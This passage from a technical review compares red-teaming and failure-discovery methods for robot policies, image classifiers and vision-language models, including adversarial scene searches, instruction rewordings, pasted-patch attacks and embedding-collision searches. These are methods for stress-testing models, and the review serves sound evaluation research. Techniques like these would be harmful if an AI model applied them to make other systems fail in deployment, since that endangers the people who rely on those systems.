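The average score peaks at a failure rate of about 63%, and a scene with a 90% failure rate scores about the same as one with 25%. RoboART's grasping arm failed about 90% of the time at the new table height, so Q-DEG would probably have discarded that height.

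In a more extreme example from an appendix, Zhao and colleagues drew each setting uniformly from its whole valid range instead of staying near the default scene. They call a scene "feasibly adversarial" if the policy fails there at least once but not every time. After 3,200 rollouts, uniform sampling had found an average of 179 such scenes for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. Zhao and colleagues explain that the policies failed consistently in the uniformly sampled scenes, so the zero is not a sign of robustness.

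Some of the scenes may have been impossible, and a tester would want to know which. Running more attempts would help, since a policy with a 90% failure rate fails 20 times in a row only 12% of the time. A person or a conventional motion planner could also try the task. These checks would take extra work, but only for scenes where all four attempts failed.

The same research group's earlier method, Q-DIG, also avoids total failures. It rewords a robot's instructions instead of changing the scene. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores each wording by p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. The score is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. *No Regrets* (2024) and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) use the same product to measure the learnability of training tasks. It suits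 that purpose because a learner gets little from tasks that it always or never solves. But when used to search for failures, it favors those that training can remove and tends to pass over the worst ones.

### What the search found

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random sampling near the default scene and with CMA-ES, giving each method 3,200 rollouts on each of the three VLAs. All three methods found hundreds of feasibly adversarial scenes. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG on π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but Q-DEG found the most on π0.5, the most robust of the three VLAs. Zhao and colleagues think Q-DEG's varied scenes led it to unusual settings that a narrower search wouldn't reach.

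They measured diversity with DINOv2, an image network not used in the search. They took the overview image from the start of each scene and computed the average cosine distance between pairs of images. Q-DEG's scenes were further apart than those of either other method on all three VLAs. This is better evidence than a count of filled cells in Q-DEG's own grid would be, but it shows only that the scenes look different. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which concerns generated scenes for industrial robots, points out that distinct layouts don't necessarily demand different capabilities from a policy.

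Some of the counted failures are also due to chance. π0-FAST fails about 3% of the time on the default tasks, and at that rate a scene has a 12% chance of at least one failure in four attempts. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) and *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) both study ways to keep a grid from filling with such flukes.

Zhao and colleagues held back 20% of each method's scenes and reran the original policies in them, which gives some idea of how much luck was involved. In every scene that random sampling found for π0.5, the policy had failed in at least one in four attempts, so its success rate during the search was at most 75%. On the rerun it was 77%, which suggests that many of those failures were flukes. In Q-DEG's scenes, π0.5 succeeded only 38% of the time on the rerun, so most of those failures were real. Surprisingly, Q-DEG's scenes were harder than those from CMA-ES, where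 π0.5 succeeded 55% of the time, even though CMA-ES optimised only for failure.

### Training on the failures

Zhao and colleagues then trained each VLA on its successful attempts in the scenes each method had found, except the held-back ones. The table gives π0.5's success rates in per cent. The uniform column comes from the appendix, and its average is calculated here the same way as the others.

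| Test scenes | Original | Random | Uniform | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 98.40 | 85.60 | 94.00 | 93.60 | 95.60 |
| Found by random sampling | 77.38 | 77.98 | 76.79 | 83.33 | 88.09 |
| Found by CMA-ES | 54.98 | 49.39 | 60.19 | 69.17 | 58.00 |
| Found by Q-DEG | 38.03 | 61.82 | 71.67 | 70.45 | 81.81 |
| Average | 67.20 | 68.70 | 75.66 | 79.14 | 80.88 |

Q-DEG raised the average from 67.20% to 80.88%, but CMA-ES reached 79.14% without an embedding. Each method did better than the other on its own scenes. Training on CMA-ES's scenes improved performance on Q-DEG's scenes by 32 points, while training on Q-DEG's scenes improved performance on CMA-ES's by only 3. So although Q-DEG's scenes looked more varied, they seem to have lacked much of what made CMA-ES's scenes difficult.

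Uniform sampling, whose results are in an appendix, also did better than Zhao and colleagues suggest. On π0.5, its average is 7 points higher than random sampling's, though they describe the two as comparable. It achieved about 60% of Q-DEG's improvement without an optimiser or an embedding, and it beat Q-DEG on the CMA-ES scenes. They didn't use it to train the other two VLAs because it had found too few usable scenes for them.

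The case for diversity is stronger on OpenVLA-OFT. Its average rose from 61.35% to 79.21% with Q-DEG, compared with 70.10% for random sampling and 64.83% for CMA-ES. Even on the scenes CMA-ES found, Q-DEG reached 75.79% and CMA-ES 48.27%. The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the gap, because the two methods found similar numbers of scenes and the original policy succeeded about equally often in both sets.

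On π0-FAST, Q-DEG raised the average from 52.17% to 56.07%, while the other two methods lowered it. This comparison is less controlled because the policy succeeded about twice as often in Q-DEG's scenes as in CMA-ES's, which gave it more successful attempts to learn from.

The training also made all three policies worse at the default tasks. With Q-DEG, the success rate fell from 98.40% to 95.60% for π0.5, from 96.20% to 93.80% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 96.80% to 89.60% for π0-FAST. Zhao and colleagues call this a minor drop that the gains elsewhere outweigh. Whether the gains outweigh it depends on how often a robot meets the difficult scenes. For π0.5, the default failure rate rose by 2.8 points, while the failure rate across the three difficult sets fell by about 19 points on average. Training therefore reduces total failures only if at least 13% of attempts take place in scenes like the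 difficult ones. The threshold is 9% for OpenVLA-OFT and 49% for π0-FAST.

### The missing comparison

These experiments don't show whether the policy embedding was responsible for Q-DEG's advantage, because every Q-DEG run used it to sort the scenes. Zhao and colleagues didn't try sorting by an external embedding or by the 25 settings themselves, so any reasonable grid might have worked as well. DINOv2 would have been an easy external embedding to try, because they were already using it to measure diversity. If sorting by DINOv2 did equally well, a tester could run the search without access to the policy's internals.

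*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) makes this sort of comparison between a method that learns its features from a robot's raw sensor data and others that use hand-coded ones. For Q-DEG, the hand-coded version might be a grid of object position against camera angle, with the same optimiser and number of rollouts.

Q-DIG shows that the approach can work without the policy's activations, though its benefits are less consistent. It uses a language model to sort instructions into eight styles, such as slang or needless adverbs. Srikanth and colleagues compared it with Embodied Red Teaming, which looks for failures without targeting any styles. After training on the instructions from each method, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 82.1% with Q-DIG and 87.3% with Embodied Red Teaming. The two methods were nearly tied on π0.5, and Q-DIG was ahead on GR00T N1.6, 49.4%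 to 36.8%. Q-DEG had a higher average than the methods it was compared with on all three of its VLAs, which might be due to the policy embedding. But the two studies changed different things and used different comparison methods, so they can't show whether the embedding was responsible.

### The trials on a real arm

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the training helps outside the simulator. They built simulated copies of two tasks in which a Kinova arm had to reach for a bowl, either in the centre of the table or next to a plate. They trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each task, gave each search method 832 rollouts, and trained the policy further on the successful attempts. They also gave the original policy the same amount of extra training on its demonstrations, so this comparison is fairer than the simulated one.

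Each version then made 20 attempts at each task on the real arm. An attempt counted as a success if the gripper got around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, even if the arm didn't lift it. Zhao and colleagues report that the Q-DEG version did best. The other versions often moved to the same wrong place, such as an empty area to the upper right of the bowl, as if they had memorised a location. With 20 attempts each, the difference between two versions' success rates has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so a difference of fewer than about six successes wouldn't be convincing.

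These trials tested the trained policies on two ordinary tasks, but didn't test whether the scenes that made the policy fail in simulation also make it fail on hardware. Training on varied scenes could improve a policy even if many of the simulated failures would never occur on a real table.

Srikanth and colleagues tested four of Q-DIG's rewordings of "push the coke can" on a real arm to see whether the simulated results held. With one rewording, the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts in simulation and none of 10 on the real arm. With another, it succeeded in 4 of 10 in simulation and 5 of 10 on the real arm. With the other two, it succeeded in at least 7 of 10 attempts in both. An equivalent test for Q-DEG would be to set up a few dozen of its failing scenes around the Kinova arm and run the original policy in them.

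## Grouping errors on real data by the model's representation

Failures found by red-teaming in a simulator might not happen on real equipment. Slice discovery avoids this problem because it starts from mistakes on real data. A tester runs a classifier on labelled images from outside its training data, turns each image into an embedding, and looks for regions where errors are unusually dense. Each region is a candidate slice, a group of inputs that share a property and that the classifier gets wrong more often than usual.

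*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and some classifiers learned to rely on the drain. These classifiers often make errors on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening. If the hospital didn't record who had a drain, nobody can directly calculate the error rate for patients without one.

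Although the individual errors are real, a slice discovery method can suggest a weakness that the classifier doesn't have, or miss one that it has.

### Three ways to search

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the target's final hidden layer, the last list of numbers it computes before its answer. Their method shines a "spotlight" on part of this space and gives each image a weight

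kᵢ = max(0, 1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖²)

where xᵢ is the image's embedding, μ is the centre of the spotlight and τ controls how narrow it is. The method then adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as large as possible:

average loss = Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ

The loss ℓᵢ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Suppose τ = 0.25, an image at the centre has a loss of 2, another at distance 1 has a loss of 1, and all the others are too far away to count. The weights are 1 and 0.75, so the weighted average loss is 2.75/1.75, or about 1.57. Narrowing the spotlight to the first image alone would raise the average to 2, so the method would tend to report single images with high loss. To prevent this, d'Eon and colleagues require a minimum total weight, which is 2% of the dataset for image models. To find a second slice, the method reduces the loss of the images the spotlight has already covered and searches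 again.

They tried this on a network that guesses gender from photographs of faces. The first five spotlights showed faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces, although the method had no labels for age, race or camera angle. In a test on Amazon reviews, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently classed as negative. Nearly all the reviews with the highest individual losses were mislabeled, so reading the worst errors one by one would have been much less useful.

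Domino uses an external embedding, usually CLIP's, and groups the images with a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several clusters. The fit of an image to a cluster is

P(cluster) · P(embedding | cluster) · P(true label | cluster)^γ · P(prediction | cluster)^γ

With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues use, the labels and predictions strongly affect the clustering, so a cluster tends to contain one type of error. For a bird detector, one cluster might contain pictures of empty sky that the detector labels as birds. Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those where the predictions differ most from the true labels. Because CLIP also embeds text, Domino can look for the phrase that best matches each cluster. In tests on natural images, the top-ranked phrase was the slice's exact name or a synonym 35–41% of the time, depending on the type of slice.

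*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which uses the target model's own activations but compresses them with scvis to two numbers per image. PlaneSpot adds the target's confidence in the correct class as a third number, clusters the images, and ranks each cluster by its error rate times its number of errors. A cluster of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, so it ranks above a cluster of 10 images with 8 errors, which scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4.

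### The target's activations against other embeddings

To compare embeddings, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model did badly. It did badly because the slice was rare in the training data, had unreliable training labels, or broke a correlation the model had learned, like the one between collapsed lungs and drains. The score was precision-at-10, the fraction of a group's ten most strongly assigned images that belong to the slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

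They then kept Domino's clustering and changed only the embedding. For trained models on natural images, CLIP did about as well as BiT, an image network that doesn't use text, and both beat the target model's own activations by nearly 15 points. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices. On chest X-rays, the target's activations were also competitive on correlation slices, but they did worst on the rare and badly labelled slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a model has to represent a feature to rely on it. A bird detector that relies on the sky represents the sky in its activations, but a detector that rarely saw a certain kind of bird may not represent that bird separately.

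This is some evidence that a target's embedding hides the target's own weaknesses, but a simpler explanation for part of the gap is that CLIP might organise images better than a small network does, whatever that network's weaknesses are. The targets were small networks trained from scratch for at most ten epochs (passes through the data), while CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Comparing CLIP with the activations of a second small network, trained on the same data without the slice's problem, would help separate the two explanations.

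Finding correlation slices may not require an embedding. On natural images, Domino's clustering found these slices less well than a baseline that sorts images by true label and predicted label. If a detector confuses sky with birds, most of its false alarms will be pictures of sky, so sorting by label already groups them together.

### Planted slices

In a real dataset, nobody knows all of a model's slices, so it is hard to tell what a method missed. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which draws simple images of squares, circles, rectangles and text, and trains a network to detect whether a square is present. To plant known slices, it gives the network false labels for one to three kinds of image, each defined by five to seven features, such as an orange striped square with text on a speckled background. After training, the network was about 99% accurate on ordinary images and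 almost always wrong on the planted slices.

Each method could return up to ten groups. A planted slice counted as found if the groups that were at least 80% pure together covered at least 80% of it. Plumb and colleagues also planted slices in a network trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

| Method | Embedding | Found in drawn images | Found in photographs |
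|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Target's, reduced to two numbers | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | Target's | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 38% |
| Domino, modified | Target's | 80% | not reported |

On the drawn images, replacing CLIP with the target model's activations raised Domino's result from 64% to 80%. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found the reverse. Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP, which was trained on images from the web, is less suited to coloured shapes.

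The way they planted the slices probably matters as well. They made each slice, which they call a "blindspot", by mislabelling its training images, so the network had to learn the features that define the slice in order to get those images, and almost no others, wrong. In a side experiment, they left the slice's images out of training instead, and the network did about as well on them as on other images in all 50 configurations they tried. SpotCheck therefore contains only slices that the target has learned to distinguish, which gives the target's own embedding an advantage. It can't show how these methods would do on a difference that the target doesn't represent.

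The results also depend on settings that are hard to choose without already knowing the slices. In a tuning test, doubling Spotlight's minimum size from 0.02 to 0.04 cut its discovery rate from 88% to 48%. PlaneSpot's results depend on how it compresses data into its two-number map. In a separate set of drawn images, it found 85% of the slices with scvis but 70% with principal component analysis, which Q-DEG uses to lay out its grid. Q-DEG might therefore separate robot scenes better with a different kind of map, though nobody seems to have tried this.

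### Why methods merge slices

All the methods found a smaller share of the slices when the network had more of them, partly because they often put two slices into the same group. Plumb and colleagues traced the images in the slices that each method missed. For PlaneSpot, an average of 57% were in groups that mixed several planted slices, and 42% were in groups with too many ordinary images. For Domino and Spotlight, about a third were in mixed groups, while 38% for Domino and 46% for Spotlight were in groups that were pure enough to count but covered too little of the slice.

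This could have happened because the embedding placed the slices on top of each other or because the clustering failed to separate them. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten configurations where at least half of the images in the missed slices had ended up in mixed groups. In eight of them, the slices were easy to tell apart by eye. The maps are made from the target model's activations, so in those eight the activations must have separated the slices too, and the clustering caused the mixing.

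This is good evidence about those eight cases, but the network had been forced to learn those slices. A target's embedding might still merge slices that differ in ways the target doesn't use, and better clustering couldn't fix that. For slices the embedding does separate, a person looking at the map could sometimes do better than the algorithm, and Plumb and colleagues suggest building tools for this.

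### What people concluded from the groups

Slice discovery methods return groups of images, and a person usually has to work out what the images in a group have in common. That person can draw the wrong conclusion even if the group looks convincing. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people. If a method returns only the other 10%, the user sees a group of zebras with people, all misclassified, and may conclude that the model always fails on such images.

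Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people form correct hypotheses from such groups. They showed 15 computer science students groups of images from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked errors at random. The students wrote 180 hypotheses about where an object detector did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then looked for up to 40 images matching each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the hypotheses.

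| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Each percentage has a standard error of 7 or 8 points, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Part of Domino's lead could come from the checking procedure, because it used CLIP to find candidate images and Domino also uses CLIP embeddings to form its groups. About half of all the hypotheses were wrong, so a team that acted on them might spend months collecting photographs its detector already handles well.

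Coherent groups were no more likely than groups overall to be real weaknesses. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown matched the student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Three students saw each group. All three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the groups, and each gave a different one for 30%.

Johnson and colleagues think the methods themselves encourage this mistake, because they look for groups with a high error rate and so tend to leave out similar images that the model gets right. The remedy is to test each hypothesis on images that the method didn't select. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes Semslicer, a tool for this that tries to find all the examples that match a description. The paper presents slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and Semslicer as a way to check them.

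### Newer evaluations

Later work ranked the older methods differently. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tested four methods on 886 public settings from Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark. Its own new method usually came first, followed by Domino, Spotlight and then PlaneSpot, which had won on SpotCheck. All four methods used CLIP embeddings in this comparison, although PlaneSpot was designed to use the target model's activations. The two rankings don't necessarily conflict, but a tester can't tell from either one which method to use on a new model.

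Less work has followed up on the doubts about what people conclude. *HiBug2* (2025) includes a user study, but it asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred and did not check whether their conclusions were correct. *GH-ESD* (2025), which tests explicit hypotheses about errors on individual objects, points out that earlier work relies mainly on precision among the top images. A group can score perfectly on that measure while containing only ten of the thousand images in a slice.

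Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, argue for going back to the target's own representation, because an external model can bring in its own biases and give explanations unrelated to how the target works. Their method needs a target that first predicts readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then makes a diagnosis from them. It groups the target's errors by the concepts it got wrong, and they report that it recovers known biases better than existing methods. However, it groups only images that the target got wrong, so someone still has to check how often the target succeeds on similar ones. It also can't name a cause that isn't among the target's concepts.

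The largest recent test on real data is *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026). They trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then grouped the 22,281 test images by the classifier's predictions and the embedding of a separate, general vision-language model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these 15 groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded attributes such as age, sex and X-ray type.

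The wider range is less impressive because the method used the classifier's predictions to form the groups, which grouping by age or sex can't do. In the group with 61% accuracy, the classifier called almost every image positive, so it caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients. Any method that collects positive predictions into one group will get a result like this, even if the patients have nothing else in common.

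Some of the other groups are more informative. In one that consisted largely of men with a high body mass index, the classifier caught only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. In another, it caught 22%, and Bissoto and colleagues couldn't identify what the patients had in common. Two groups with support devices such as tubes had similar profiles, but the classifier's detection rates for them differed by 24 percentage points. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) raises the related concern that groups found from learned representations may be hard for clinicians to interpret. An unexplained group can still give a hospital a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which patients need a second reading.

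### Looking for errors outside the dataset

Slice discovery can only group errors that are already in the dataset. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the target model's embedding to look for new errors. Its method, SNAFUE, finds ordinary pictures that make a classifier give a particular wrong answer when pasted into a photograph. For example, pasting a cat onto an envelope tends to make the classifier label the envelope a carton.

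SNAFUE uses an image generator to optimise artificial patches that cause a desired error in the target classifier. It passes these patches and 265,457 natural images through the classifier, and picks the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the patches. It leaves out images that the classifier already associates with the intended wrong answer. SNAFUE uses the embedding only to find these candidates. It chooses among them by pasting each into 50 photographs at random positions, running the classifier, and keeping the ten that best cause the error.

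Casper and colleagues ran 5,000 of these attacks on pairs of classes that the target often confuses, such as envelopes and cartons. Of the 50,000 patches they kept, 6.9% caused the intended error at least half the time. For comparison, they cut patches from pictures of the class they wanted the classifier to predict, and 10.4% of those succeeded. Pasting in part of a carton unsurprisingly works better than pasting in a cat, but the error is less interesting. SNAFUE sometimes finds errors of this kind too, such as when it made the classifier mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants by pasting in African elephants.

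The comparison doesn't show how much the embedding helped. SNAFUE tests 300 candidate pictures and keeps the best ten. Casper and colleagues found that testing more candidates gave better patches, so some of the success comes from trying many pictures. Testing 300 random pictures per attack would show how much better the embedding's suggestions are than random ones.

The method did much worse on unrelated classes. In 100 attacks that tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time. The artificial patches usually met that threshold, so the classifier had the weakness, but the natural pictures with the most similar activations rarely triggered it. SNAFUE compares the activations of each patch on its own, and patches with similar activations may affect the classifier quite differently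 inside a larger picture.

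## How a search inherits the target's blind spots

A method that judges or groups inputs by the target's own embedding depends on that embedding capturing the differences that matter, so it should be worst at finding failures caused by the target's blind spots. This argument is exact when two inputs have identical embeddings, but much weaker when their embeddings are only close.

### Two cups with one embedding

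Let φ(x) be the target's embedding of an input x, and suppose that the target chooses its action from φ(x) alone, by some rule g:

action = g(φ(x))

If φ(x) = φ(x′), the target does the same thing for x and x′. If no action is right for both, it must fail on at least one. A search that scores inputs by their embeddings also gives x and x′ the same score, since s(φ(x)) = s(φ(x′)) for any scoring function s. So when the target fails on only one of them, the search can't rank the failure above the success.

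Suppose a robot has to lift two white cups of the same shape, one paper and one ceramic. The paper cup slips if the grip is below 2 newtons and crumples if it is above 4. The ceramic cup needs 8 to 15 newtons. A person can tell the cups apart by the paper cup's seam, but the policy gives them the same embedding. If the policy grips with 3 newtons, it lifts the paper cup and drops the ceramic one. If it grips with 10, it crushes the paper cup and lifts the ceramic one. At 6 newtons, it crushes the paper cup and drops the ceramic one.

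Varying the grip at random doesn't solve this. If the policy uses 3 newtons 70% of the time and 10 newtons otherwise, it succeeds with the paper cup 70% of the time and with the ceramic cup 30% of the time. No grip works for both cups, so the two success rates can't add up to more than 100%. The policy must therefore fail at least half the time with one of the cups.

*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for yes-or-no questions about images and shows that exact collisions can occur in real systems. Most vision-language models shrink an image before processing it, and some patterns of pixel changes vanish completely in the shrinking. The team used such a pattern to hide a change that reverses the correct answer. The model then receives identical inputs for the original and changed images, so it gets exactly half of the answers right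 on average, however long it reasons. Of 20 image-resizing set-ups, 17 allowed pairs like this. The pairs are artificial, and the team presents them as a way to test other methods, not as an explanation of everyday errors.

### When embeddings are close but not identical

Two ordinary photographs almost never have exactly the same embedding. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that if a model processes two inputs deterministically and the results differ at all, some decision rule can give the right answer for both. High similarity between two embeddings therefore never proves that the target can't distinguish the inputs.

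High similarity makes the job harder, because the rest of the network has to magnify a small difference. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) derives a bound that applies to the cups. If we scale embeddings to length 1, two embeddings with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. At c = 0.95, the distance is about 0.32. The grip has to rise by at least 4 newtons between the cups, from 4 to 8, so the policy needs a slope of about 13 newtons per unit of distance. At c = 0.9999, it needs a slope of about 283. A policy that steep might also change its grip in response to small, irrelevant differences, such as a shadow.

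Researchers measured how much closeness in embedding space matters on chest X-rays. For each X-ray showing a disease, they checked whether an encoder (a network that produces embeddings) placed it closer to X-rays without the disease than to others with it. Simple classifiers trained on the embeddings missed 30.1% of these X-rays, nearly twice the 16.5% miss rate for the rest, but still caught most of the badly placed ones. A near-collision is therefore a good reason to run the target, but a tester can't tell from it alone whether the target will fail.

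### The damage depends on the embedding's job

Suppose the policy was trained on paper cups but never ceramic ones, and it grips both with 3 newtons. Each type of search treats the ceramic cup differently.

| Job of the embedding | How the method treats the ceramic cup | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Predict failure from distance to ordinary inputs | It is as close to them as a paper cup | The method calls the bad case normal |
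| Predict failure from the nearest labelled rollout | It gets the outcome of a paper cup | The method predicts success unless a ceramic cup is among the labelled examples |
| Sort failures found in rollouts | The robot drops it, and the method records the failure | The failure may replace, or lose its place to, a different one at the same point |
| Propose conditions to test | It shares a point with the paper cup | The search may never try it |

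RoboART, in the first row, is the most exposed to the target's blind spots because it never runs the robot to check a prediction. RoboMD, in the second row, uses other networks, so it mostly inherits their blind spots instead of the target's. Its text descriptions could also separate the cups if someone had written "ceramic" in them.

A sorter such as Q-DEG loses less, because a rollout doesn't depend on the embedding. If the policy gripped with 6 newtons, it would crush one cup and drop the other. But both failures would fall in the same grid cell, which keeps only one scene, so an engineer might fix the crushing and never learn about the dropping.

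A proposer can miss the failure altogether. If it favours points it hasn't visited, it gets no reward for trying the ceramic cup after the paper one, because both have the same embedding. If it generates a scene from each point, the scene could contain either cup, since the embedding doesn't determine which.

Many serious failures don't involve a blind spot, though. When the table height changed, the grasping arm's embedding changed too, which is how RoboART predicted the drop in performance. The policy encoded the difference but still moved the arm wrongly. An embedding search can find failures like this one, so it is still useful despite the limit shown by the cup argument.

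### Does the embedding contain everything the target uses?

The cup argument holds only if the target has no information except φ(x). A red-teaming method usually reads the embedding from one layer at one moment, and may compress it further. The cups might look the same in the first image, but a wrist camera could show the ceramic cup's thick rim as the gripper approaches, and the policy could then tighten its grip. The search would then have a blind spot that the target lacks. The same can happen when Q-DEG compresses thousands of numbers to two.

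Li, Koh and Du (2024) found a large effect of this kind in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. CLIP's image encoder produces one embedding that summarizes the whole image and 576 others for small patches of it. CLIP matches images to captions using the summary embedding. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, uses the patch embeddings from the same encoder, which LLaVA's training left unchanged. Li and colleagues gave both models pairs of photographs that differed only in whether one object was to the left or the right of another, and had them match each photograph with a caption.

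| | Single photographs correct | Both photographs in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

CLIP nearly always chose the same caption for both photographs, getting one right and one wrong, as it would if their embeddings collided. But the encoder hadn't lost the information, since LLaVA-1.5 could use it. A version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on only the summary got 8.7% of pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way on the patches. A search based on CLIP's summary would wrongly suggest that LLaVA-1.5 confuses left with right.

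The prompt can also affect which images an embedding distinguishes. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-1.5 into an embedding model and got 95.1% of the left–right pairs correct when the prompt included a question about the image, but none without it. A robot policy that follows instructions might likewise separate two scenes under one instruction but not under another, so a tester should extract its embeddings with the instruction it will receive in use.

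Distance can also mislead by increasing when a change is harmless. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested image search and found that large visual changes don't necessarily make the search fail. A small distance, on the other hand, may be justified even between two images with opposite labels if they have enough else in common, as *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) points out. Photographs of the two cups would share the table, the lighting and the robot, so a similarity of 0.99 could be reasonable even though the policy depends on the difference reflected in the remaining 0.01.

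*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes almost empty images, with under 1% of their pixel values changed, that score as close to a target picture as real photographs do. A proposer that can choose any image could easily end up at one of these, and its closeness to a known failure would be meaningless.

### Using collisions to find failures

The best reply to the cup argument is that a search can look for collisions, and so for the target's blind spots, by using a second network as a reference. If the target's embedding puts two inputs together and the second network's embedding keeps them apart, the pair is a candidate failure.

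Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, did this for systems that turn text into images. Their method, MultiMon, picks the 150 sentence pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings from a large collection, counting only pairs whose similarity is below 0.7 according to DistilRoBERTa, a text-only network. One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then looks for patterns in the pairs, such as ignored negation or quantities, and writes new pairs that fit each of the 14 patterns found.

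MultiMon counts a new pair as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. Tong and colleagues chose that threshold by comparing CLIP similarity with the errors people saw in the images. The error rate generally rose with similarity and jumped at 0.88, where 65% of pairs led to a wrong image.

The main test compared 100 pairs from MultiMon with 100 from a baseline that differed only in its first step, where it started with random pairs of captions. Each pair went to one of four image generators, and two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing which method had produced the pair. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the baseline's, a gap too large to be explained by chance with 100 pairs each. Because only the first step differed, the result is also good evidence that looking for collisions helped. Q-DEG's embedding lacks this kind of evidence.

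A tester could instead ask a language model to guess what CLIP gets wrong. When Tong and colleagues tried this without showing the models any colliding pairs, the models named only 2 of the 14 patterns, and an average of 29.3% of the resulting pairs passed the 0.88 threshold. When the models saw the colliding pairs, 12 of the 14 patterns passed at least half the time. A current language model would probably do better than these 2023 models, if only because CLIP's weaknesses are now well known.

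### The same idea with images

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), by Tong and a different group of co-authors, applied the method to photographs. The team searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which have a CLIP similarity above 0.95 and a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. They expected DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, to capture more visual detail. People then picked out a difference in each pair that CLIP's embeddings had not captured and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

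The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 image pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the questions for both images correctly, so guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. In late 2023, GPT-4V and Gemini were the only models tested that beat guessing on pairs, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%.

Models have improved a lot since then. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) reports that GPT-5 gets 87.7% of the questions and 77.3% of the pairs right. Among smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 47.3% of the pairs, but the newer Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gets only 20.7%, even though Qwen3-VL uses an encoder based on SigLIP 2 instead of CLIP, according to *AppCon-Bench* (2026).

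Small differences on MMVP don't mean much, because the score depends on how people run the test. LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 18.7% of the pairs right in *ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) but 36.0% in the version by Li and colleagues, who turned the questions into captions. GPT-5's improvement is too large to explain this way.

A new model can also score high on MMVP and still have blind spots, because the pairs target one CLIP encoder from 2021. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 79.7% on questions about mirrors but 27.5% on counting. To find a new encoder's blind spots, a tester would have to search for collisions in that encoder.

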